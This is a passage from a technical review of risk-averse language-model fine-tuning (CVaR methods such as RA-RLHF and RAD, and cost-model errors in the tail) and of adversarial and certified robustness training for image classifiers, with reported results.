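| Half as many failures on hard prompts | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The worst-prompt measure does not reflect the first improvement because it excludes easy prompts. The per-prompt measure does not reflect the second because a quarter of the responses to hard prompts still have a loss of 10, more than enough to fill the worst tenth. The pooled measure reflects both here, but if a fifth of prompts were hard, their failures alone would fill the pooled tail, and failures on easy prompts would no longer affect it.

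### Training on the lowest-scoring responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to RLHF. Its method, RA-RLHF, pools the tail across a batch. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on good examples and repeats three steps.

1. Draw B prompts, generate a response to each, and score the responses with a fixed reward model.
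2. Keep the B₀ responses with the lowest scores.
3. Update the model on those responses alone, using PPO and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

B₀ starts equal to B, so the program trains on full batches for a set number of iterations. B₀ then shrinks at a constant rate until it reaches αB, where it stays. For example, in a run of 100 iterations with batches of 100 and α = 0.4, the program might use full batches for 30 iterations, drop about one more response per iteration until iteration 95, and finish on the worst 40. The full batches are meant to prevent blindness to success. PPO probably helps too, because it compares each response's score with a critic's prediction, so a low-scoring response that scores above the prediction still becomes more likely.

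Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, an already dated model with 117 million parameters. In one task, the model had to finish film reviews on a positive note. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after RA-RLHF. The gain from RLHF to RA-RLHF is uncertain because the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51, respectively. The gains in avoiding toxic text were smaller but clearer, from 1.69 to 2.06 on one dataset and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another, with standard deviations below 0.08. A single run on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J also improved the sentiment score, from −1.51 to −1.11.

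The tail-risk objective made language modelling slightly worse. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a fixed sample of good text is under the model, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the review task. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward on 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

RA-RLHF also beat ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts, which is surprising because ordinary RLHF trains for that average. The ordinary runs had probably not converged. If so, part of the benefit came from concentrating updates on the prompts with the most room for improvement, and longer ordinary training might have achieved the same.

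### Sampling rare failures on purpose

RA-RLHF can learn only from bad responses that the model happens to produce. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers a response's probability only when it samples that response, so the remaining failures get fewer and fewer direct updates as training succeeds.

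Their method, RePULSe, adds a second loss to the ordinary one. A second language model learns to produce responses that score badly but that the main model might still give, and the added loss lowers the main model's probability of giving them. The target for this second model is, for each prompt,

main model's probability × exp(−β × reward),

so the tail is per-prompt, and a larger β concentrates on worse responses. A mixing weight sets how much the added loss counts against the average-reward loss.

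Zhao and colleagues first tried RePULSe on a problem small enough that they could compute the probability of failure exactly. A small model completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and any completion containing a word from a list of mostly swear words counted as bad. Standard methods quickly made bad completions less likely but then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced their probability much further, with almost the same average reward. Because RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, the researchers gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair.

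### One model for many risk levels

RA-RLHF needs a new training run for every α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so a developer can change the level of caution after training. They use the per-prompt tail. (They describe RA-RLHF as doing the same, although its algorithm ranks responses across the whole batch.)

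They also replace the hard selection of the worst responses with a learned threshold. Let G be a response's reward minus the penalty for drift. A small network predicts a threshold η from the prompt and α, and the response's training score is

η − (1/α) × max(η − G, 0).

This is the standard CVaR formula, written for rewards instead of costs. It resembles return capping with a learned cap, and it lets the model learn from good responses as well as bad ones.

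To make the model respond to α, Liu and colleagues add five sets of adjustments to some of its weights and use a small network to set how they are mixed. On Pythia-70M, this increased the parameter count by about 1% and training time by about 8%. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The table shows results on prompts from the Safe RLHF project. Each figure is the CVaR of the negated cost, so higher is safer, and the standard deviation over five runs is about 0.2.

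| Training | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF, a separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single model nearly matches four specialised ones, but so does the RA-RLHF model trained at α = 0.1. That model even beats the α = 0.9 model at the 0.8 level, so on this task a developer could train for the worst tenth and never adjust α. A developer would relax α to make the model more useful, but this task measures only harm. The sentiment task does show some trade-off. At the 0.8 level, the α = 0.1 model scored 0.79 and the α = 0.9 model scored 0.89, although the standard deviations were about 0.25.

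Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing α. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* instead adjusts caution during deployment to keep the measured tail risk near a target.

### Risk at every token

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at each token instead of to whole responses. The value of a partly written response is the risk measure of the values it could have after the next token, and those values are calculated the same way until the response ends. Such nested measures are usually more cautious than a single CVaR over finished responses, because the caution builds up at every step.

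The method, RSA, builds on SACPO. It trains a model for helpfulness first and then trains that model for safety on preference pairs. The safety loss is the DPO loss with an extra term, which sums the following quantity over the tokens of each response:

the risk measure, over possible next tokens z, of log(π_r(z)/π(z)),

where π_r is the helpful model and π is the model in training. With an ordinary average as the risk measure, this is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. With CVaR, it depends on the extreme values of the ratio. In the theory, the ratio stands in for the safety cost, just as probabilities stand in for reward in DPO. In practice, the extra term measures how far the new model has drifted from the helpful one, so a small tail here need not mean that harmful responses are rare or mild.

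One variant trains the safety stage with a fixed multiplier that is deliberately too large, then averages the resulting model's weights with those of the helpful model. This avoids adjusting the multiplier during training.

Zhang and colleagues report that RSA balances helpfulness and safety better than Safe RLHF or SACPO on 129 ordinary and 83 adversarial prompts, as judged by another language model. They also used R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 conversations, to measure how well versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct detect dangerous behaviour. The SACPO version caught 83% of the dangerous cases but correctly cleared only 23% of the safe ones. The version trained using RSA with CVaR caught 81% and cleared 49%, a large reduction in false alarms. However, R-Judge measures whether a model recognises danger in a conversation, not whether it avoids harmful responses, and neither test estimates the tail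 of harm.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu and colleagues start from first-order stochastic dominance, a stronger requirement than a limit on one tail. Let Q(u) be the cost at position u when all of a model's responses to all prompts are sorted from mildest to worst. The requirement is that the new model's Q(u) is no higher than a reference model's at any u. Equivalently, the new model exceeds any given cost no more often than the reference does. When this holds, the new model is at least as good on the mean, on CVaR at every level and on every other spectral risk measure.

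Two models often fail to dominate each other in either direction, so the method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses a number instead. It maximises reward, less the usual drift penalty, subject to

∫ w(u) × max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The integral adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model is better. The weights w(u) are those of a spectral risk measure, so the developer can choose equal weights to target the mean or CVaR weights to target the tail.

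This constraint is weaker than dominance because it doesn't count quantiles where the new model is worse. Suppose the new model lowers the cost by 20 across the mildest 90% of responses and raises it by 200 in the worst 10%. With equal weights, the integral is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which passes a requirement of 10 even though the average cost rises by 2. With CVaR weights, the integral would be zero and the model would fail. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the matching risk measure falls by at least κ if no quantile gets worse, and they argue that training usually comes close to meeting this condition.

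One round of training works as follows.

1. Generate two responses to each prompt and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. Pool the costs, compute their quantiles, and compare these with the reference model's.
3. Work out how much the integral would change if each quantile moved slightly. The integral is equivalent to an optimal-transport problem, the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, and a small entropy term makes it smooth enough to differentiate.
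4. Give each response a safety credit for every quantile that its cost does not exceed, in proportion to that quantile's effect on the integral.
5. Update the model on reward plus λ times the credit, and adjust λ to enforce the constraint.

The exact derivative of a quantile divides by the density of costs at that quantile. The density is unknown, so step 4 uses an approximation that leaves out the division, which changes the objective. With equal weights and a new model that is ahead at every quantile, the exact credit would fall in proportion to a response's cost, as in a constraint on the mean. The approximate credit depends only on the cost's rank, so a response just above the highest quantile gets no credit, the same as a catastrophic one. This protects training from a single absurd score but discards information about how severe the worst responses are.

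Ignoring the bad gaps also means that, apart from the effect of smoothing, the integral does not change when a quantile improves slightly but remains worse than the reference's, so the constraint gives the model no credit for the improvement. Lowering harm in general will probably improve those quantiles anyway.

### What RAD gained and lost

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B using seven sets of weights. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a mean-cost limit of −10, which was comparably strict because the reference model's mean cost was near zero. The CVaR version used the worst 10% of responses. The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's responses as safe, compared with 93% of responses from the model trained with Safe RLHF.

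The "average cost" column shows the improvement over Safe RLHF on an arbitrary scale, and negative numbers mean a worse average. The last two columns come from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses to each prompt was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

| Weights | Safe responses, % | Average cost | HarmBench wins over Safe RLHF, % | HarmBench losses, % |
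|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92 ± 5 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 39.8 ± 8.4 |
| Single quantile | 88 ± 10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 31.8 ± 9.7 |
| CVaR | 97 ± 0 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 24.9 ± 6.6 |
| Linear | 94 ± 3 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | 34.2 ± 2.8 | 28.9 ± 13.4 |
| Wang | 96 ± 0 | +5.7 ± 5.0 | 24.7 ± 1.7 | 25.5 ± 8.1 |
| Power | 96 ± 1 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 20.7 ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1 | +8.2 ± 11.0 | 28.0 ± 6.1 | 19.9 ± 2.2 |

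CVaR weights gave the highest share of safe responses and clearly improved the tail they targeted. However, the reward model preferred CVaR's responses less often than Safe RLHF's, so the extra safety came with some loss of helpfulness. Average cost also got worse, as expected, because CVaR gave no weight to 90% of the quantiles. That increase might be harmless on its own, since making an already safe answer more guarded has little value. The power, exponential and Wang weights, which rise smoothly towards the tail, reached 96% safe responses with helpfulness about level with Safe RLHF. They look like the better choice, and they blend the average-case and worst-case objectives because every quantile keeps some weight.

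It is harder to say how much of this is due to the tail weights. RAD and Safe RLHF use different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the cleanest comparison is between CVaR and equal weights within RAD. They differ by five points, the same as the standard deviation for equal weights. Chittepu and colleagues also tested only one budget for Safe RLHF, and a stricter one might have reached 97% too.

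On HarmBench, only power weights have a large lead relative to the variation between runs. Exponential weights lead by 8 points, which is suggestive. The leads for CVaR, linear and single-quantile weights are no larger than the standard deviation of one of the two scores being compared. All the trained models easily beat the reference model.

### When the tail is made of scoring errors

The same cost model was used in training and to classify responses as safe or unsafe in the main comparison. This is more worrying with a tail objective, because the responses with the highest costs include both truly harmful ones and ones with large scoring errors.

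As a model gets safer, the cost model's errors take up more of its measured tail. Dai and colleagues report that the cost model trained on all three rounds of Safe RLHF data classified 85.8% of test responses correctly. For a rough calculation, we can assume that it makes errors at the same rate on safe and harmful responses. If half of a model's responses are harmful, 86% of those the cost model flags are harmful. If only 2% are harmful, that figure drops to 11%, and most of the flagged tail consists of false alarms. The very highest scores may be more reliable than this.

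The errors are also systematic, since keywords can trigger them. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model flagged even a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Tail training would penalize such responses most, so a model could learn to avoid certain words or whole subjects without becoming safer.

Optimising for high reward has a similar problem at the other end of the distribution. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) warns that rare, extreme reward scores can dominate methods that steer a model towards high-scoring responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) lists possible sources of such scores, including miscalibrated reward models and responses unlike the training data. The harm differs, though. Training for high reward pushes the model towards responses that are scored too highly by mistake, whereas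 training to avoid high cost pushes it away from harmless responses that are wrongly flagged, so useful answers are lost. Harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe never enter the tail, so training does nothing about them.

The harms that the cost model misses matter most after training, because the language model has learned to avoid whatever the cost model flags. Peng and colleagues' results for RePO fit this pattern. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model did, although the two evaluations used mostly different prompts. RAD's results fit it more loosely. CVaR weights had a four-point advantage under the cost model that nearly disappeared under GPT-4o-mini, again on different prompts.

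Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the large gain from training was not just an artefact of the cost model. They used a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, to score the safety of responses on the Safe RLHF prompts. The untrained model won none of its comparisons with the risk-conditioned model. Separately trained RA-RLHF models won between 52% and 56% of theirs, close to the near tie under the cost model. But a win rate is an average over comparisons, so it gives little information about the worst responses. To measure those, Liu and colleagues suggest asking people to score several responses to each prompt and averaging the lowest scores, but they leave this to future work.

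## Adversarial and certified losses in classifier training

The worst loss that a small change to an image can cause is too hard to compute exactly, even for a modest neural network, so researchers train on estimates of it. An attack searches for a damaging change and gives an adversarial loss, which is never above the true worst case. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, gives a certified loss, which is never below it. If L* is the true worst-case loss on an image,

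adversarial loss ≤ L* ≤ certified loss.

In testing, accuracy under attack overstates the share of images that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. Verified accuracy, the share for which a verifier has proved this, understates it. The two can differ widely. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) cites 57.7% accuracy under attack on the large photograph collection ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, meaning that each pixel value can move by up to 4/255 of its range. The best verified accuracy at the time was 9.5%, on a shrunken version of ImageNet and at a quarter of that radius.

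### From an even mix to the pure worst case

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave clean and perturbed images equal weight:

½ × loss at x + ½ × loss at (x + ε × sign(g)),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which takes only one extra gradient per image. Such tiny changes matter because they add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the output by εmn.

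On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this training cut the error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also cut the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, trained with a different stopping rule, averaged 0.78% error on clean digits. Without adversarial examples, the larger network's error was 1.14%, worse than the smaller one's, so the adversarial examples had evidently kept it from overfitting. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified at least 86% of the attacked digits. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally throughout and did not try other weights.

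A single-step attack can miss nearby perturbations that raise the loss much more. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random allowed point and takes many small steps, returning to the nearest allowed point whenever a step goes too far. The paper also dropped the clean term and minimised only the highest loss the attack could find, averaged over images. The clean image still has some influence because it is one of the allowed points, so L* can't be lower than its loss. But improving the network on clean images doesn't reduce the training loss unless the loss on the worst perturbation also falls.

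Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, though it can't rule out an isolated point where the loss is much higher. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly classified more than 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images. The networks also had to be considerably larger than accuracy on unperturbed images alone would require.

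### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the clean term back. They start from the identity

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within the allowed radius of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, minimises a smooth stand-in for this sum, averaged over images:

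L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, y is the correct label, x′ is a perturbed version of x, and β is the mixing weight (1/λ in the paper). The first term compares the clean prediction with the label. The second compares the clean and perturbed predictions and does not use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. But when the network misclassifies an image, the second term still rewards it for giving the same wrong answer on perturbed versions of that image.

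The program finds x′ by adding a tiny random shift to the image and then taking PGD steps that push the two predictions apart. Without the shift, the search could not start, because the predictions are identical at x′ = x and the gradient there is zero.

Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 with a small network and a radius of about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % |
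|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 added about 4.2 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 1.1 points for each point lost. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and increased accuracy under attack by 4.6 points, so an easy task may involve little trade-off between the two.

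On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method. The blended objective thus gave higher accuracy even under attack, which is what the pure worst-case objective trains for. With β = 6, accuracy under attack rose to 56.61% and clean accuracy fell to 84.92%.

A developer can also combine the two objectives by choosing how often to train on clean images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the perturbation radius at random during training and puts extra weight on radius zero, which leaves the image clean. On CIFAR-10, doubling that weight improved a small network's accuracy at every radius tested, from 0 to 8/255. On a wider network, it raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points. A mixing weight tuned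 on one network may therefore not suit another.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting robustness must reduce accuracy on clean data. In a small version of their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches it 90% of the time. Another 100 weak features are each normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label. The average of the weak features gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can reverse the sign of each weak feature's mean, and the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 90% with or without the attack. To score higher on clean data, a classifier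 has to use the weak features, which the attacker can reverse.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. After the shift, the features taken together indicate the other label, so a classifier that changes its answer has arguably made no mistake. The same objection applies to Zhang and colleagues' toy example, in which points lie on a line and the labels alternate between intervals as wide as the distance the attacker can move a point. A perfect classifier therefore fails on every point under attack, while one that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

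*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that in the standard image collections, pictures from different classes are far apart compared with the perturbations. If any two images with different labels are more than twice the perturbation radius apart, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest image is right on all the images and their allowed perturbations. The paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to these tasks. However, building that classifier would require the labels of the test images, so the argument shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but not that anyone can learn it from the training images.

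*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) shows that in linear regression, adding correctly labelled perturbed examples can raise the error on clean data even when a perfect predictor exists, because a model can fit a limited sample and still be wrong elsewhere. More data should therefore help. Robust self-training uses an ordinary classifier to label extra images, then trains the robust classifier on these and the original images. On CIFAR-10, this improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone.

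Training on adversarial examples can raise clean accuracy on large photographs. Xie and colleagues showed this in 2019 by changing batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and variance over the batch. Because clean and adversarial images have different means and variances, they kept separate statistics for each and used only the clean statistics at test time. This method improves clean accuracy, but it does not produce a network that is robust without a trade-off.

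In practice, robust classifiers are still usually less accurate on clean data than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 points, for a mild attack on CIFAR-10, to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. One of these gains depends on a baseline with only a similar architecture, and the other may reflect a dated baseline, since Bunzel used original training recipes where better ones exist.

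Some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training seems to bring no gain in robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied CIFAR-10 images that a classifier gets right but that an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual radius. Training with smaller perturbations on these images hardly changed robustness, while clean accuracy varied with the perturbation size. Doing the same on the other images badly damaged robustness. The allowed radius may also be too large for every image. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the training radius from 8/255 to 10/255 late in training lowered one method's clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised its accuracy under a strong attack only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

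The conflict between average-case and worst-case objectives is probably not inherent to these datasets, but no known training method avoids it. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

### Bounding the worst case with intervals

A classifier trained adversarially may still fail against a better attack. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the loss. The most common way to compute this bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each number in the network with a range and computes each later range from the earlier ones.

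Take a network with one input x, whose clean value is 1 and whose allowed range is 0 to 2. It has two hidden units,

a = max(x, 0) and b = max(x − 1, 0),

and its output is the margin z = a − b + 0.5, the score of the correct class minus that of the other class. The answer is right when z is positive. IBP proceeds as follows.

1. The input x lies between 0 and 2.
2. Therefore a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1.
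3. The lowest possible z uses the lowest a and the highest b, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The answer is right, but IBP can't prove it. The margin is x + 0.5 for x below 1 and 1.5 from there upwards, so its true minimum is 0.5. IBP's bound is too low because it combines a = 0, which occurs only at x = 0, with b = 1, which occurs only at x = 2, even though both units depend on the same x.

With the usual loss log(1 + exp(−z)), the clean loss is 0.20, the true worst-case loss is 0.47 and the certified loss is 0.97. A gradient attack that starts below x = 1 reaches the true worst case at x = 0. An attack that starts above 1 doesn't move, because the output is flat there, and gives a loss of 0.20.

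Each layer of a full network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants. If the inputs lie in intervals with centres c and half-widths r, the output intervals have centres Wc plus the constants and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Because |W| has no negative entries, effects that would cancel under W add up instead, so errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer.

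Suppose a layer turns p and q into p + q and p − q, and the next layer does the same to the results. The outputs are 2p and 2q. If p and q lie between −1 and 1, the true outputs lie between −2 and 2, but IBP gives −4 to 4. Each further pair of such layers doubles the overestimate, so after six layers the ranges are eight times too wide. (This assumes that every unit stays in the region where max(·, 0) changes nothing.)

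After training, a developer can tighten the bound with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. In the small network, splitting at x = 1 is enough. For x between 0 and 1, b is 0 and z is at least 0.5. For x between 1 and 2, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so z is at least 0.5. Since z is positive in both cases, the answer is proved. Large networks may need an enormous number of cases, so this works only if training has already kept the ranges fairly narrow.

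Minimising the certified loss keeps the intervals narrow by favouring weights that rely less on cancellation. This restricts what the network can compute and reduces clean accuracy. Training with tighter bounds consistently produces worse networks than training with IBP, even though tighter bounds would seem to remedy this. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. IBP is also used outside image classification, for example to bound how far a reinforcement-learning policy's output can move when its observations are perturbed.

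### Moving from clean to certified loss

At the start of training, the ranges are so wide that the certified loss gives little useful guidance. Gowal and colleagues, who popularised IBP training in 2018, increased the radius slowly from zero and minimised

(1 − κ) × clean loss + κ × certified loss,

with κ rising from 0 to 0.5 over the same period. The network therefore learns to classify before it has to be provably robust. A final κ of 0.5 keeps an average-case term to the end, while later versions that went up to 1 finished on the certified loss alone.

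CROWN-IBP (2020) added a second gradual transition, from tighter bounds based on linear functions to plain IBP. In 2021, Shi and colleagues dropped both transitions and instead used batch normalisation, a special weight initialisation and an extra penalty to keep the ranges under control, which made training much shorter. Most later work followed this approach.

### Losses between the two bounds

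De Palma and colleagues proposed mixing the two estimates of the worst case. They call a family of losses expressive if a single number α moves it continuously upwards from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the certified loss at α = 1. (This α is a mixing weight and has nothing to do with the level of CVaR.) Their simplest example, MTL-IBP, is

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × certified loss.

α sets the balance between an optimistic estimate of the worst case and a pessimistic one. Neither term is the clean loss, so α does not directly trade the average case against the worst case. Clean accuracy still depends heavily on α because the pessimistic term restricts the network most.

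CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss. Exp-IBP multiplies the two losses, raised to the powers 1 − α and α. In the small network above, if the attack succeeds and α is 0.5, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.72, CC-IBP 0.69 and Exp-IBP 0.68. SABR, an older method, is also expressive. It applies IBP to a small box around the point the attack found, and α sets the size of the box.

The table shows De Palma and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. "Standard" is accuracy on clean images, and IBP is training on the certified loss alone.

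| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 | 63.78 | 53.71 | 35.27 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61 | 61.65 | 53.97 | 35.04 |
| SABR | 79.89 | 63.28 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| IBP | 68.06 | 56.18 | 48.94 | 34.97 |

At the smaller radius, MTL-IBP gained 12 points of standard accuracy and 7 points of verified accuracy over IBP, even though the IBP network was twice as wide. At 8/255, it gained 4.4 points of standard accuracy and only half a point of verified accuracy. SortNet, an architecture that limits how much its output can change when its input changes, did better than all of them at 8/255, with 54.84% standard accuracy and 40.39% verified accuracy.

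The best α also depended on the radius. For MTL-IBP, it was between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255 but about 0.5 at 8/255. At the small radius, branch and bound can compensate for loose ranges after training, so training needs to narrow them only slightly. Branch and bound is less effective at the large radius, so training must narrow them more. Even with an α of 0.001, the certified term can have much more than a thousandth of the influence, because it can be many times larger than the adversarial term in a network with wide ranges.

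Earlier work had assumed that the best training loss would be the one closest to L*. De Palma and colleagues tested this on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using five values of α at each radius. Because L* is impractical to compute, they compared the training losses with a tighter upper bound on it, computed by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each pair of classes. The model with the lowest sum of clean loss and this bound did not consistently have the training loss closest to the bound. At a radius of 2/255, the best models' training loss was above the bound and therefore above L*. At 8/255, it was below the bound, so it could have been above or below L*.

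The branch-and-bound figures in the comparison covered only 100 images, so small differences mean little. Still, accurate estimation might not matter much, because the training loss has to produce a network that a verifier can handle, and an overestimate that penalises wide ranges may do this better than an exact figure.

Implementation can matter as much as the formula. In 2021, Fan and Li used the same loss with α = 0.5 as a baseline, within a more complicated training scheme, and 26.2% of images passed an IBP check at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues got 34.6% with the same α and check, and they credit the improvement to better initial weights and regularisation.

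A certified term can also help when nobody intends to verify the network. Training against one-step attacks takes little compute, but it sometimes causes catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists those attacks but fails almost completely against PGD. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that Exp-IBP prevented this when tuned to do so. In a few settings, it matched or beat training against a five-step attack. On shallower networks with longer training, IBP alone beat training against a ten-step attack at large radii. These settings were favourable, and training against multi-step attacks remains the stronger choice in many others.

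### Comparing whole fronts

Each row of the table above uses a single setting of each method. A different α, learning rate or training length would have given different accuracies, and researchers prefer different compromises. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore compared Pareto fronts of standard and verified accuracy in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

For each of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, an automatic search tried 300 settings per benchmark, in three runs of 100. It varied the mixing weights together with the learning rate, the schedules, the strength of the attack and the radius used in training. Fully verifying every candidate would have taken too much computation, so the search used bounds that are quick to compute, and branch and bound was run only for the settings on the final Pareto front. The search also excluded extreme trade-offs,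 such as models with less than 60% standard accuracy or less than 40% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

The new fronts almost always beat the published settings on both measures. SABR improved by more than 1% on both at 2/255, and CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6% in standard accuracy over its best published result. The older methods had looked worse than they were, partly because researchers had stopped moving gradually from clean to certified loss, which Kaulen and colleagues conclude was a mistake. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the search favoured more weight on the clean loss and longer schedules, and κ was among the settings that mattered most.

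At 8/255, this removes most of the apparent progress since IBP. All four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are ahead where standard accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP are ahead where verified accuracy is high, but the differences are modest throughout. A developer who wants high standard accuracy at this radius can use a 2018 method that blends clean and certified loss.

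The advantage of mixing adversarial and certified losses holds up, but only at small perturbation radii. At 2/255, and at 1/255 on TinyImageNet (a smaller relative of ImageNet), the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP are the only ones on the combined front. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved both standard and verified accuracy by about 2% over earlier results. SABR tends to have higher standard accuracy and MTL-IBP higher verified accuracy, though MTL-IBP's margin at 2/255 is small. Kaulen and colleagues judge that the gains from recent methods at these radii are larger than earlier papers suggested, especially on clean images.

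All these figures are probably somewhat too high. De Palma and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, as is common in this field, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to keep the results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, every front was strictly worse.

The compute required also makes fair comparison harder. Verifying the candidate MTL-IBP models at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the front unchanged. Trying fewer settings did more harm, so researchers with a fixed amount of compute should prioritize tuning over long verification runs.

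### Learning from robust teachers

Adversarially trained networks have much better standard accuracy than certified ones. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) uses adversarially trained networks as teachers for certified ones, a process called distillation. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and stays fixed. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between its features (the values that enter the final layer) and the teacher's.

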